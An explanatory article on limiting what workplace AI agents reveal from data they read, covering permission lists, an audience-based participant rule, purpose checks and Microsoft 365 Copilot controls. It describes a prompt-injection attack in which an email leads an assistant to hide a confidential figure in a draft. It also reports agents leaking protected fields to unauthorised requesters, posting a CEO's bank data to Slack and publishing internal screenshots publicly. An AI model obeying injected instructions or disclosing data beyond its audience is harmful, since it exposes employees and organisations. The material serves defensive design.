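# Controlling what AI agents disclose about data they have read: permissions, revocation and administration

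## What is the difference between what an agent may read and what it may say?

An AI agent is a language model that can search, read and act through tools on someone's behalf. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons about a goal, picks an action such as running a search, observes the result, and repeats these steps until the task is done. Companies connect agents to their mail, shared folders, chats and databases so that an employee can ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer drawn from files the employee has never opened. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and Teams, is one example.

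A general-purpose model's training data normally doesn't include a company's internal files. The model gets them through retrieval, in which software finds stored documents or passages and adds them to the model's context. The context is all the text the model has available when it writes an answer, including the question, the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. Any of this text can appear in the answer, word for word or in paraphrase.

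Office software has long controlled information with permission lists (also called access control lists), which name the people and groups who may open each document. A permission list works well when opening the document is the only way to learn its contents. But an agent reads the document and then writes something new, perhaps for someone who isn't on the list. So an organisation also needs disclosure rules, which govern what an agent may say and to whom.

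An invented company with three documents makes the difference easier to follow. Its permission lists look like this:

| | Restructuring plan | Salary table | Staff handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR director | can open | can open | can open |
| Finance chief | can open | can open | can open |
| Payroll clerk | no access | can open | can open |
| Analyst | no access | no access | can open |

### From the question to the answer

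Suppose the HR director asks the company's agent what severance pay for the sales department will cost in the spring. To answer, the agent needs the restructuring plan, which lists the posts that will be cut, the salary table, which gives the pay for each post, and the handbook, which has the severance formula.

Microsoft describes how Copilot handles such a question. The app sends the prompt to Copilot, which searches the mail, chats and documents the user can access and adds what it finds to the prompt. Microsoft calls this step grounding. The language model then writes a response to the expanded prompt. Copilot processes that response further before the user sees it, and according to Microsoft's training material, this step includes security, compliance and privacy reviews. The answer then appears in the app, and the exchange stays in the user's chat history.

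A rule can act at five points along this route, the earliest of which is the search. Retrieval software ranks documents by relevance and ignores authorisation, as Arceo and Narsing point out in *Securing the Agent* (2026), so a confidential text can come up because it scores highest. If the analyst asked about job losses in the spring, the restructuring plan would be the best match in the company. A rule at the search removes any documents the asker is not allowed to open from the results. Microsoft applies this limit to Copilot, which can reach only data that the signed-in user has permission to see.

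The next point of control is entry into the model's context. Software can find a document but pass the model only its title or a link. While the model is writing, a rule is usually an instruction in the context, such as a ban on discussing individual salaries, and it works only as far as the model follows it. An output filter can then inspect the finished answer and block or trim it before anyone sees it. The last point is delivery, which matters because a paragraph that is safe to show the HR director may do serious harm in a channel that the whole company reads.

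Early rules, which keep restricted text out of the model's context, are more reliable because the model cannot leak text it never received, but they also prevent it from using that text for legitimate tasks. Late rules can be more precise because the software can check the actual answer and its recipients, but it has to recognise restricted information after the model has reworded it.

When language models only answered questions, developers could enforce privacy at one place, by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco give five reasons why that no longer works for agents:

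- An agent draws on many kinds of source at once, and each exposes data in its own way.
- It works in steps, and sensitive text passes through search queries, tool calls and working notes long before there is an answer to filter.
- It keeps a memory, so data from one session can surface in another, for a different user.
- It acts with delegated authority, which is often wider than the task requires.
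- Whatever it redacts or withholds makes its answers less useful.

The last item is more of a drawback than a gap in protection, but the others are gaps. For example, if the agent sends the sales department's salaries to an outside calculation service to work out the severance bill, that service has the salaries before the model answers the HR director. A filter on the final answer would not catch this, because the answer contains only the total.

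### Reading, using and telling

Every answer an agent gives from a document depends on three decisions: whether the agent may read the document, whether it may use it for this task, and whether it may disclose the contents to this audience. Permission lists settle only the first, but many systems treat permission to read as permission to use and disclose.

Permission to read a record does not include permission to disclose it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has a second agent review the draft, and sends the result to a partner outside the organisation. The assistant needs access to the source to read the records, permission to disclose them to a hosted service if it processes them there, and authority to share the draft with the reviewer. The final delivery has its own conditions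 on content, recipient and approval.

The decision about use is the least familiar of the three, although database researchers worked on it long before there were agents. In what they called purpose-based access control, the system grants access for a stated purpose and checks each request against it. The payroll clerk in the example opens the salary table every month to pay people. If the clerk asks the agent to rank colleagues by salary the week before the clerk's own pay review, the permission list still allows the request because the person and the document are the same, even though the purpose is wrong.

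Valente and Zalewski (2026), security specialists at Google's parent company, offer a similar case in *Beyond Zero*. Their imaginary agent SalesGenie is authorised to read sales reports and tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. An older check allows the request because the user and the agent have valid identities and may use the application. The system they propose also compares the document with the user's work assignment. If the two don't match, the user must confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. The system needs information about what people are working on, which it gathers from personnel and project records. Most companies' records are probably not detailed enough for this, and people's real purposes are often not recorded in any database.

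*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) examines the same gap for individual data fields. In its test sessions, the agent legitimately has a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in its context, and each field is marked to show whether the agent may pass it on. The failure happens without a break-in, when the model copies a prohibited field into a call to an outside tool.

Lahjouji and Colaco point to contextual integrity as a way to decide what an agent may say. Under this theory of privacy, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the setting, the roles of sender and recipient, and the norms between them, not only on whether the information is secret. When the HR director asks for a draft message to all staff about the coming year, the agent may read the restructuring plan, and may well need it to avoid writing something false, but it must not tell the staff what the plan contains.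 The audience is everyone who will be able to see the answer, including people who did not ask. Microsoft warns that its Channel Agent, which answers questions in a shared Teams channel, checks the permissions of the person asking but not those of the other members.

Agents do not reliably decide, unprompted, what a requester may be told. *EAIR* (2026) reports a test of ten models in human resources, finance and security settings. Specialist agents with privileged access handled requests from people who had no right to some of the fields, and they disclosed protected fields in 73 of 90 episodes. The specialists had a channel for asking about authorisation but used it in six episodes, always for business questions such as which fiscal year applied. No specialist asked who the requester was or what that person could receive.

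Another reason to separate rules about what an agent may say from rules about documents is that language models produce conclusions that appear in no source, as *Contextual Candour* (2026) observes. The severance bill is one such conclusion. None of the three documents contains the figure, so no permission list covers it. The paper also observes that organisations already regulate information by type and role, wherever it is stored. It proposes adjusting the detail of a response to the recipient's authorisation, so the head of sales might learn the size of the cuts without learning the names.

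### Two reasons to withhold an answer

People who want to stop an agent "leaking" can mean two different things. The first is stopping it from revealing a document to someone who has no right to read it, as when the analyst asks about the restructuring plan. The permission list already correctly denies the analyst access, so the engineering task is to make every part of the agent enforce that list.

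The finance chief, by contrast, is allowed to open the plan, but the board may not want an agent to summarise it. The board may fear that a short summary will be shared more widely than a forty-page file, or it may object to a model processing the text at all. The permission list can't enforce this, because an agent acting for the finance chief has the finance chief's access, so the organisation needs a separate rule. In Microsoft's products, an administrator can let people view a file while Copilot gives them a link to it instead of a summary.

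Rules on what an agent may read and rules on what it may say can be enforced in different places, which affects which agents they bind. For Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, testers asked Copilot and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise the same file in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared company files. When the user had no access to the file, none of the four could read it. When the user had access, the other three read the file, but Copilot stopped because a data loss prevention policy barred it from processing the file. Administrators set such policies to detect marked or sensitive content and block a given use of it. Microsoft used these tests, which date from May 2026, to make a sales case against competitors, and a policy written for Copilot could hardly have been expected to govern Claude. The results are still instructive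 because SharePoint enforces its permission list on every tool that requests a file, while the rule against summarising applied only within Copilot.

### Oversharing

Permission lists are often wrong in practice, although we have treated them as correct so far. Microsoft calls oversharing, where documents are open to far more people than anyone intended, one of the most common risks organisations face when they introduce Copilot.

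*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a December report for *Fortune*, begins with a comedy sketch in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security firm Zenity, told *Fortune* that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells products for monitoring agents, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the causes John lists are ordinary enough to be believable: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that no one has reviewed in years.

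According to Bargury, companies built their permission systems for humans and relied on the effort of searching to keep people from finding sensitive files. A curious employee with enough time could always have found the salary file, but few people bothered. An agent keeps searching after dead ends, so it can find files that most employees would not have spent the time to look for.

This argument predates AI agents. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of records that were technically public but took unreasonable effort to find. *Obscurity* (Hartzog and Selinger, 2013) applied the idea to a new Facebook search tool. Facebook's managers stressed, correctly, that people could search only for what they could already see, which is also how Microsoft describes Copilot. Hartzog and Selinger replied that better search removes a protection even though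 no privacy setting changes.

The fault lies partly with the permission lists, since a company that left its restructuring plan open to everyone had already lost some control of it. Hartzog and Selinger concede that a determined searcher could always get through, but they also expected much of the harm to come from well-meaning searches, as it does in the sketch. Brenda was not snooping, so deterring snoopers would not have protected her employer. She asked for help with her goals, and the plan came up because it was relevant to them.

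The exposure is also widespread. John cites Microsoft's figure that more than 80% of *Fortune* 500 companies use active agents built with low-code or no-code tools. Poireault's *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey in which only 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Rules against summarising can also fail. In February 2026, a code error let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails that such rules should have protected.

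Suppose the finance chief saves a copy of the restructuring plan to a site that everyone in the example company can open. The analyst asks the agent for help with next year's goals. The search returns only files the analyst may open, the task is ordinary, and only the analyst sees the answer. Every check passes, and the analyst learns that the post ends in the spring. The permission list does not show whether somebody gave access deliberately or left it in place by accident.

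## Whose permissions should limit an answer?

Suppose the company deletes the stray copy of the restructuring plan, so that all its permission lists are correct again. The software still has to check somebody's name against a document's list before the agent uses the document. It could check the agent's own account, if there is one, or the name of the employee who set up the agent, the person asking the question, or anyone else who may see the reply.

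### Searching as the user or as the agent

An agent can search as the user. When the user signs in, the agent receives a token that represents the user and sends it with every request to the document store. The store then applies its permission lists as if the user had tried to open the file directly, so the analyst cannot get the restructuring plan even if the agent's developers made mistakes.

Other agents search under a service identity, an account that belongs to the software. Developers choose this for agents that run overnight, when nobody is signed in, or when they have copied the company's documents into one index to speed up searches. The account has to be able to read whatever any user might ask for, so developers add a filter. The agent sends the user's name along with the query, and the search software removes the documents that this user may not open. (It usually works from its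 own copy of the permission lists, which can be out of date.)

The analyst can still get the restructuring plan if the agent sends a request without the filter. For example, the developers might filter the search but forget the function that opens a document from a link. The store would then return the plan, because the agent's account is allowed to read everything. Security engineers call this kind of fault a confused deputy, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

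Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes the same fault. Okta, which sells software for managing identities and permissions, argues that an agent's effective permissions should be the overlap of what the agent may do, what the user may do and what the resource exposes. If developers treat the agent as an ordinary service application, the user's permissions no longer limit what it does. In Okta's example, Alice plans pay and may read salaries but not change them, while Bob runs finance and may do both. If the agent can change salaries and its software ignores who is asking, Alice could change them through the agent.

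Okta's *What is the AI last-mile problem?* proposes working out where the agent's and the user's permissions overlap before the agent gets a token. The identity system checks whether the agent may act for this user, whether it may reach this resource, and what the user may do there. It then issues a short-lived, single-use token that covers only what passes all the checks.

The agent's own permissions can also be much narrower than they usually are. Sharma and Grossman (2026) observe in *AC4A* that current agents tend to get all-or-nothing access. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, the user has to give it access to the whole calendar. Their software intercepts each call the agent makes, determines which permission the call needs, and blocks it unless the user has granted that permission. The HR director could use such a system to let the agent read only three files for the severance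 estimate. Narrow permissions don't stop an agent from inferring what it can't read, though. If an agent may read only this week's calendar and finds a meeting marked "weekly", it can infer that the meeting is also on next week's calendar.

Searching with a user's permissions also helps only if the agent uses the right user's permissions. In a post for Okta, *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) retells a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in. A chief financial officer sets up an agent in a Slack chat channel, and the agent signs in with the officer's credentials. A junior analyst asks for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent fetches budgets, pay plans and executive salary schedules, all of which the officer may read. It posts its answer to the channel, where everyone learns the chief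 executive's salary.

If the agent had searched with the analyst's permissions, it would not have found the salary schedules. But if the officer had asked the same question in the same channel, a search with the officer's permissions would have led to the same disclosure. Microsoft's Channel Agent has this gap because it checks only the permissions of the person who asks.

### The participant rule

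Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, propose closing the gap by checking everyone. Under their rule, a document may enter the model's context only if every participant in the interaction may read it. (They apply the same principle to models that a company trains on its own files.)

The rule is easy to write as a formula. Let *A* be the audience of an answer, and let *R(d)* be the set of people who may read document *d*. The software may place *d* in the context only if

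*A* ⊆ *R(d)*

which means that everyone in *A* is also in *R(d)*. When an answer draws on several documents, the condition has to hold for each of them, so the audience must lie within the group of people who may read them all.

In the example company, the HR director's question about the severance bill now gets a different answer in each place:

| Where the HR director asks | Audience | Documents that may enter the context | What the agent can answer |
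|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | HR director | Plan, salary table, handbook | The full severance bill |
| Channel with two colleagues | HR director, finance chief, payroll clerk | Salary table, handbook | The severance due for any named post, but not which posts will go |
| Channel with all four employees | HR director, finance chief, payroll clerk, analyst | Handbook | The severance formula |
| Email to an outside lawyer | HR director, lawyer | None | Nothing from the company's files |

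The draft leaves out the plan because the payroll clerk is not allowed to read it, and the salary table because the analyst is not allowed to read that. The lawyer is not on any of the reader lists, so the draft leaves out the handbook too.

The permissions of people who are only copied on a message count too. If Bob emails Alice and copies Charlie, Bhatt and colleagues require the software to check all three people's permissions before the agent retrieves material for a reply. In a shared document, the audience is everyone with permission to read it, including those who have never opened it.

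The rule also covers conclusions that appear in no source, such as the total severance bill. If everyone who sees the total may read all three files behind it, each of them could have calculated it, so the software doesn't need to judge how sensitive it is. But the agent may not give the analyst the total, even if the board would be happy to announce it, because it depends on documents that the analyst may not read.

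### Why the check comes before the model reads

Bhatt and colleagues test their rule against an attack on an email assistant. Bob emails Alice, who asks her assistant to draft a reply, and the assistant searches her mailbox for useful material. Bob cannot open anything in that mailbox, but his email contains a prompt injection, a hidden instruction that the assistant follows as if Alice had given it. The draft can then include a confidential figure disguised as an ordinary detail, so that Alice reads the draft and sends it without noticing the leak.

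A check on the incoming message cannot reliably stop this, because Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in the same words and be entitled to it. The requests differ in who will receive the answer. An output filter may not recognise the disguised figure, and such filters generally have no information about what Bob may read. Both kinds of check still catch some attacks.

Comparing two sets of names gives the same result every time. Bob isn't allowed to read the document that contains the figure, so the document never enters the model's context. Neither a hidden instruction nor a mistake by the model can then put the figure in the reply.

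The paper allows one exception, when Alice reviews the assistant's drafts. The assistant may then ask for her explicit consent to use a document that Bob cannot read. If it sends mail without review, the software must leave the document out. Consent is useful only if Alice knows which document she is releasing and agrees before the model reads it. Approving the finished draft isn't enough, because in the attack she approves a draft whose real contents she cannot see.

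With the HR director's consent, the agent could use the plan and the salary table in the email to the lawyer. The paper doesn't address whether the HR director has the authority to consent. Bhatt and colleagues discuss Alice's control over her own sensitive information, which suits a personal mailbox. But the restructuring plan belongs to the company, and being allowed to read it doesn't mean the HR director may release it to an outsider. A company that allows consent also has to record who may give it and for which documents.

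Okta, which sells products for this purpose, proposes much the same rule as Bhatt and colleagues. In Kolhe's version, the system finds out who is in the channel, calculates what every one of them is allowed to see, and gives the agent a token that reaches only that material. The agent in the financial officer's channel would then be unable to read the executive salaries. Okta says its permission service can do the calculation in milliseconds, but Kolhe offers no test results.

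Kolhe also cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, as examples of software that checked who could fetch data but not who would receive it. The four cases are less alike than this description suggests. In ServiceNow's product, an attacker who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee, so an audience check would have used the employee's permissions and allowed the request. In Microsoft's Copilot, the data left through a web address that the attacker controlled. A check on the people in the conversation would have missed this unless the software also treated every outside address as a recipient.

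### Facts that come from conversations

Much of what an agent learns comes from conversations, which, unlike documents, often have no permission lists. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) extends the participant rule to agent memory, the facts and notes that an agent keeps between sessions. Liu's system records who was present when the agent learned each fact and treats those people as the fact's readers. The agent may use the fact later only if everyone present at that time belongs to that group.

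Suppose an HR director has a personal agent. The director, the finance chief and the payroll clerk agree in one thread on a date for the March pay run. In a separate chat, the director and the finance chief settle the number of job cuts. When the director later writes to the clerk alone, the agent is allowed to use the date but not the number. If the software can't tell who is present, it lets the agent use only public facts.

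In the 79 synthetic scenarios of *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), no forbidden fact entered the context. Liu acknowledges that this is expected, because the software excludes such facts by construction. Liu also measured how much useful material the rule excludes, using 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. The comparison system, which picked facts by relevance alone, placed forbidden ones in 82% of its contexts. The two systems with the audience check placed none in 200,000 contexts.

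The stricter systems retrieved 97% of the relevant facts that the audience was entitled to see among their top five results, against 67% for the relevance-only system, where forbidden facts about other people had displaced permitted ones. On one type of question, the relevance-only system did as well as the others when there were no such competing facts, but fell from 97% to 62% when there were eight. A system that kept a separate memory for each conversation found 74%, because it couldn't use what the same people had said in other conversations.

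When an agent searches under a service identity, developers can filter out forbidden items before or after ranking. Liu also tested the second option, ranking everything and then removing forbidden items from the top 20. This worked equally well, but only because the test never had enough forbidden items to fill all 20 places. In a company with hundreds of confidential files about one reorganisation, those files could fill all 20 places, and an employee would get no answer even though a permitted document existed. Checking permissions before ranking avoids this.

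The 82% figure measures what reached the model, not what appeared in its answers. Liu also counted answers that gave one participant's fact in place of another's, and found 7 in almost 10,000 for the relevance-only system and none for the others, too few to prove a difference. The protection also depends on correct identities. If the software matches a phone number or email address to the wrong person, it will apply the rule to that person instead.

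### What the rule costs

Adding a person to an audience often reduces the material an agent can use in its answer, and never increases it. In the example company, a channel of four people is enough to limit the agent to quoting the handbook. In a channel of several hundred, the agent will have little beyond what the whole company may read, so it can't help much with work that depends on confidential files.

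Liu's version for conversations blocks even facts that everyone present already knows. For example, if the HR director tells the finance chief the announcement date on Monday and tells the payroll clerk on Tuesday, the agent may not use either record when the three meet on Wednesday, because neither conversation included all of them. Liu accepts this loss because the alternative is software that guesses from the content who knows what, and a wrong guess would leak information.

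Answering people separately can recover some of the lost usefulness. *Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system in which a planning model receives an externally supplied list of authorised users and prepares a separate response for each user, either sharing the resource or politely declining and offering other help. The finance chief could get the severance bill while the clerk gets the formula. This only works if each reply goes to its recipient alone, so in a shared channel the agent would have to send the confidential part in a private message.

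A refusal can also disclose information. If the agent tells the channel that it can't discuss the restructuring plan while the analyst is present, the analyst learns that there is a plan. The instructions in *Harness-MU* forbid notes that name the person who does have access, and one lookup function in Liu's system returns the same "not found" response for a missing item and a forbidden one. With that response, though, the HR director can't tell whether the agent failed to find the plan or withheld it.

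A permission list that is too strict does more damage under the participant rule than under a check of one user. If somebody forgets to add the finance chief to the salary table, a check of one user inconveniences only the finance chief, but the participant rule denies the table to every conversation the finance chief joins. A list that is too generous defeats the rule. While the restructuring plan was on a site that the whole company could open, it would have passed the test in every channel. Bhatt and colleagues leave the detection of such errors to future work, and Okta sells a product for reviewing permissions.

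### Leaving the decision to the model

Developers could avoid some of these drawbacks by telling the model who is present and letting it judge what to disclose. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this in 265 workplace scenarios with no attacker. In two of its designs, each employee had an agent that could see only that employee's information, and the agents exchanged messages to complete a shared task such as assigning work. All the agents had strong instructions to protect privacy. The researchers knew which colleagues were entitled to each fact but used this only for scoring.

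Between 10% and 34% of the facts that a colleague was not supposed to see reached that colleague's agent in at least one of three runs, depending on the model and the design. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. File access was correctly divided in every case. The leaks occurred when an agent passed on facts it was allowed to read and no software checked whether the recipient was also allowed to read them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding private and shared memory raised the share of facts that reached the wrong user from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

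Software could have blocked these leaks by applying the researchers' list of colleagues entitled to each fact to every message and memory store. Companies rarely have such a list for individual facts, and people don't fully agree on who belongs on it. In the cases they checked, human reviewers agreed with the benchmark about who may see a fact 81% of the time.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chat software usually labels messages as coming from the system, the user or the assistant. When several people talk to one agent, the software puts all their messages under the "user" label and adds their names as text, so the model has to keep track of who is who.

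Yang and colleagues gave 26 models a protected resource, such as a salary database, and a list of authorised users. Some of the simulated users lied about their authority. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping the information from unauthorised people but only 60.4 for serving authorised ones. Claude Sonnet 5 served authorised users better, at 84.1, but its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came closest to doing both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for usefulness. Even those scores would be hard to accept for a salary table, where a permission list would either grant or deny each user access.

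### Answers sent to the wrong place

The participant rule assumes that the software correctly identifies where an answer will go. In October 2026, news outlets reported that an AI agent called Grok Bot had exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a chief executive, in his company's Slack. Two accounts give different causes, and neither mentions an attacker. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, connects the leak to agents that shared one cloud computer. *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, attributes it to confusion over chat names.

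If the agent confused two chats, a permission check at search time might well have passed, because the agent would have collected the bank data for a private chat with Mac alone and then sent the result elsewhere. If the cause was the shared computer, one agent could have come across another's files without running any search that a rule could limit. In both cases, the software would also have needed to check, before delivering the message, that everyone actually in the channel was allowed to read each source behind it.

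In another case, agents themselves exposed internal images to the wrong audience. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, reports that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 such images in public collections on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations and included customer billing records. The developers had asked coding agents to show colleagues how a program looked before and after a change. GitHub's command-line tool could not attach pictures to a private code review, so the agents put the screenshots in new public collections and linked to them from the review.

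The reviewers were a suitable audience, so a check of their permissions could have passed. But anyone on the internet can view an image at a public address. According to Glow, 93% of the cases were under employees' personal usernames, so companies that checked only their own GitHub accounts would have missed them.

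## Can people be allowed to read a document while the agent is forbidden to summarise it?

To let people read a document but stop the agent from summarising it, a company needs a control that treats the agent differently from the person it works for. Checking the audience is not enough. When the finance chief asks about the restructuring plan in a private chat, the permission list and the participant rule both let the agent use the plan, even if the board doesn't want it summarised.

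Microsoft sells several such controls for Microsoft 365, its office software package. With the three main ones, an administrator can encrypt the file itself, apply a data loss prevention (DLP) policy to Copilot, or restrict the search that Copilot depends on with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery. Under all three, people who could already open the file still can. Each control has gaps, but Microsoft closed several of them during 2026, so older guides are often wrong about what Copilot can reach.

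### Encryption without the right to copy

Microsoft's encryption for Office files comes with separate usage rights. The VIEW right lets a person open and read a file, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text out of it. Companies used these rights long before Copilot existed. Microsoft gives the example of a "Do Not Forward" email, which the recipient can read but can't forward, print or copy from.

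Copilot treats a summary as a kind of copying. It can summarise an encrypted document only if the person asking has both VIEW and EXTRACT rights. Microsoft applies the same condition to Cowork, its agent for long tasks that run across several applications.

To protect the restructuring plan this way, an administrator creates a sensitivity label, a mark such as "Highly Confidential" that software can act on, and sets it to encrypt every file that carries it. The administrator then chooses what each group of readers may do and leaves out the right called "Copy and extract content" (EXTRACT). This is easy to get wrong because the default permission level, Editor, includes EXTRACT. A file can therefore be labelled "Highly Confidential" and encrypted but still be open to Copilot. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to open a labelled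 file and check its usage rights before they assure the legal department that Copilot can't read it. Word for Windows can show these rights, and lists the relevant one as "Copy".

With the label in place, the finance chief can read the plan in Word but can't use Copilot while it is open. If the finance chief asks Copilot Chat about the job cuts, Copilot may link to the plan but won't summarise it. The finance chief also can't copy a paragraph into an email or a table into a spreadsheet. For someone who has to work with the figures, that may be a bigger nuisance than losing Copilot. Bertram recommends this control for a few files that no machine should ever read.

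Its great advantage is that the restriction stays with the file. If someone saves the plan to a laptop or memory stick, the encryption goes with it. According to Bertram, the encryption blocks summaries even in places where a DLP policy for Copilot doesn't apply.

There are exceptions, though. Whoever encrypts a file always keeps every right to it, so if the HR director applied the label, they can still have Copilot summarise the plan. Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser can use encrypted content from the tab the user is looking at, even if the user lacks EXTRACT, unless the company also runs DLP in Edge. And if a file's label doesn't encrypt anything, as with a label called "General", and somebody restricts the file separately, Copilot Chat can return its content to a person who has VIEW but not EXTRACT.

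SharePoint also has an older, similar-looking library setting that stops people copying text, but it applies only when somebody downloads a file. Copilot can still summarise the file while it is in the library.

A company that wants to exclude Copilot completely can use Double Key Encryption, in which Microsoft holds one key and the company holds the other. Microsoft can't decrypt the file alone, so Copilot can't use it for anyone, including the file's author. The company has to run its own key service, which is a lot of work if it only wants to keep Copilot out of a few documents.

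### A policy that keeps Copilot away from labelled files

If the company wants people to keep copying text as usual, it can use a DLP policy. Such a policy only limits what Copilot may put into an answer and, according to Bertram, does not change anyone's permissions.

The administrator creates a policy in Purview, Microsoft's console for data protection, and applies it to Copilot. The administrator then lists the labels to exclude and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing the content. In Microsoft's worked example, a fictional company excludes everything labelled "Personal" or "Highly Confidential". The labels don't have to encrypt anything. According to Microsoft, a change can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, but *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working* (Redmond, 2026) describes a much longer wait for some new policies. The rule also requires one of Microsoft's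 more expensive licences. According to Bertram, a company on the cheaper E3 plan can buy Copilot but needs an add-on to use this rule.

Under such a policy, when the finance chief asks Copilot about job cuts, it displays a notice that it left out some relevant content because of the organisation's policy. Redmond (2026) reports in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* that administrators can now choose where the link in this notice leads, so a company can send people to its own explanation. If the finance chief opens the plan in Word, the policy disables Copilot's functions there.

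The excluded file can still appear among the answer's citations, where anyone with permission to open it can reach the original. This is a problem when the file has been overshared. Brenda, the employee in the comedy sketch, learned of her dismissal from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". A DLP policy would have stopped Copilot from telling her that her job ended in February, but Copilot might still have given her a link to a file with that name, which she could open.

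#### What the policy misses

Until 2026 the policy covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's storage for individual users, because the service behind Copilot looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address. A file on a laptop has no such address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel or PowerPoint would instead read the label and pass it on, so the policy would work wherever the file is, including on the user's own computer. After a delay, Microsoft scheduled the rollout to begin in mid-April. Existing policies needed no changes.

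In September, Microsoft (2026) planned to bring Cowork under the same policy as Copilot. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, a monthly review of changes for administrators (Hoitingh, 2026), listed it as covered in November. Companies that already had a Copilot policy did not have to write another for Cowork.

According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, the policy also did not cover calendar invites or emails sent before 1 January 2025. The agent could therefore still summarise an old email thread about an earlier round of redundancies, or an invitation with a list of affected posts in its agenda, whatever their labels.

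Files that users attach to their prompts leave a wider gap. The finance chief can download the plan, drag it into a prompt and ask for a summary. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP examines only the text typed into the prompt, and Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, warned on 1 December that uploaded and linked files were still not scanned. The finance chief might not even mean to get round the rule, because attaching a file is an ordinary way to ask about it, especially after Copilot has failed to find it.

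Administrators can add a rule that checks the text typed into a prompt for what Microsoft calls sensitive information types, which are recognisable kinds of data such as credit card or passport numbers. When the rule finds a match, Copilot either declines to answer or answers without searching the web, depending on what the administrator chose. This does little to protect the restructuring plan, because a paragraph about closing the northern sales office contains no such numbers. The finance chief could paste it into the prompt and get a summary.

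### The failure of February 2026

The policy can also fail on content it is meant to cover. According to John, Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, despite companies' DLP policies meant to prevent this. The error affected messages in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft said it had addressed the issue.

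The fault affected sent mail and drafts, which narrows the harm considerably because people can normally read what they have written themselves. As John describes it, Copilot processed text that the company had told it to leave alone. This was a minor incident for a company worried about employees reading each other's mail, but a more serious one for a company whose lawyers had decided that no AI model should process certain correspondence, since much of that correspondence sits in those folders.

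The administrators had set up the policy correctly, with the right labels and the right action, so checking it in Purview would not have revealed the fault. It would have shown up only if somebody had asked Copilot about a labelled message in one of the affected folders. Encryption would not have been a dependable second barrier either. A sender who encrypts a message keeps all the rights to it, including EXTRACT, so Copilot may still summarise it for that sender.

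### Files that nobody has labelled

A policy based on labels does not cover files without them. Old files are the main problem, because people rarely go back to label them. In November 2026, Microsoft announced on its *information protection and governance* blog that an organisation could automatically label up to 500,000 files a day, five times the previous limit. At that rate, a company with ten million unlabelled files would need at least 20 days to label them all, assuming the software could identify the right label for each file.

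The same announcement, made for Microsoft's Ignite conference, describes a control that doesn't need labels. When Copilot finds a file that might help with an answer, the control will check whether Purview has detected sensitive data in it, such as financial information or personal identity numbers, and can stop Copilot from using the file. Microsoft also plans to extend the check on prompts to attached and linked files, which would narrow the upload gap. Both are due in public preview in January 2027. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reports that the control for unlabelled material will also cover emails and extend to Cowork.

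However, Purview must first detect what a file contains. It classifies files when people create, open or share them, so it may never have examined a contract that nobody has touched for years, even though Copilot can still find it. Microsoft sells a scan for such files and plans to make the scan repeat automatically when Microsoft improves its detectors or a customer adds new ones.

In the example company, this is likely to help more with the salary table than with the restructuring plan. The table probably contains bank account or national insurance numbers, which software can recognise. The plan may contain only department names, dates and job titles, which also appear in thousands of harmless files. The company could define its own detector for the project's code name, if the project has one and people use it consistently. Otherwise, protecting the plan still depends on somebody deciding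 that it is confidential and labelling it.

Another DLP control, which works without labels, keeps emails from outside the organisation, or from domains the company doesn't trust, out of Copilot's answers, while employees can still read them. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) lists June 2026 for the preview and June 2027 for general release. The control could also help against prompt injections that arrive by email.

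### Hiding a site from Copilot's search

Restricted Content Discovery blocks Copilot from accessing whole sites. It suits a company that knows where its sensitive files are but hasn't labelled them or checked who can open them.

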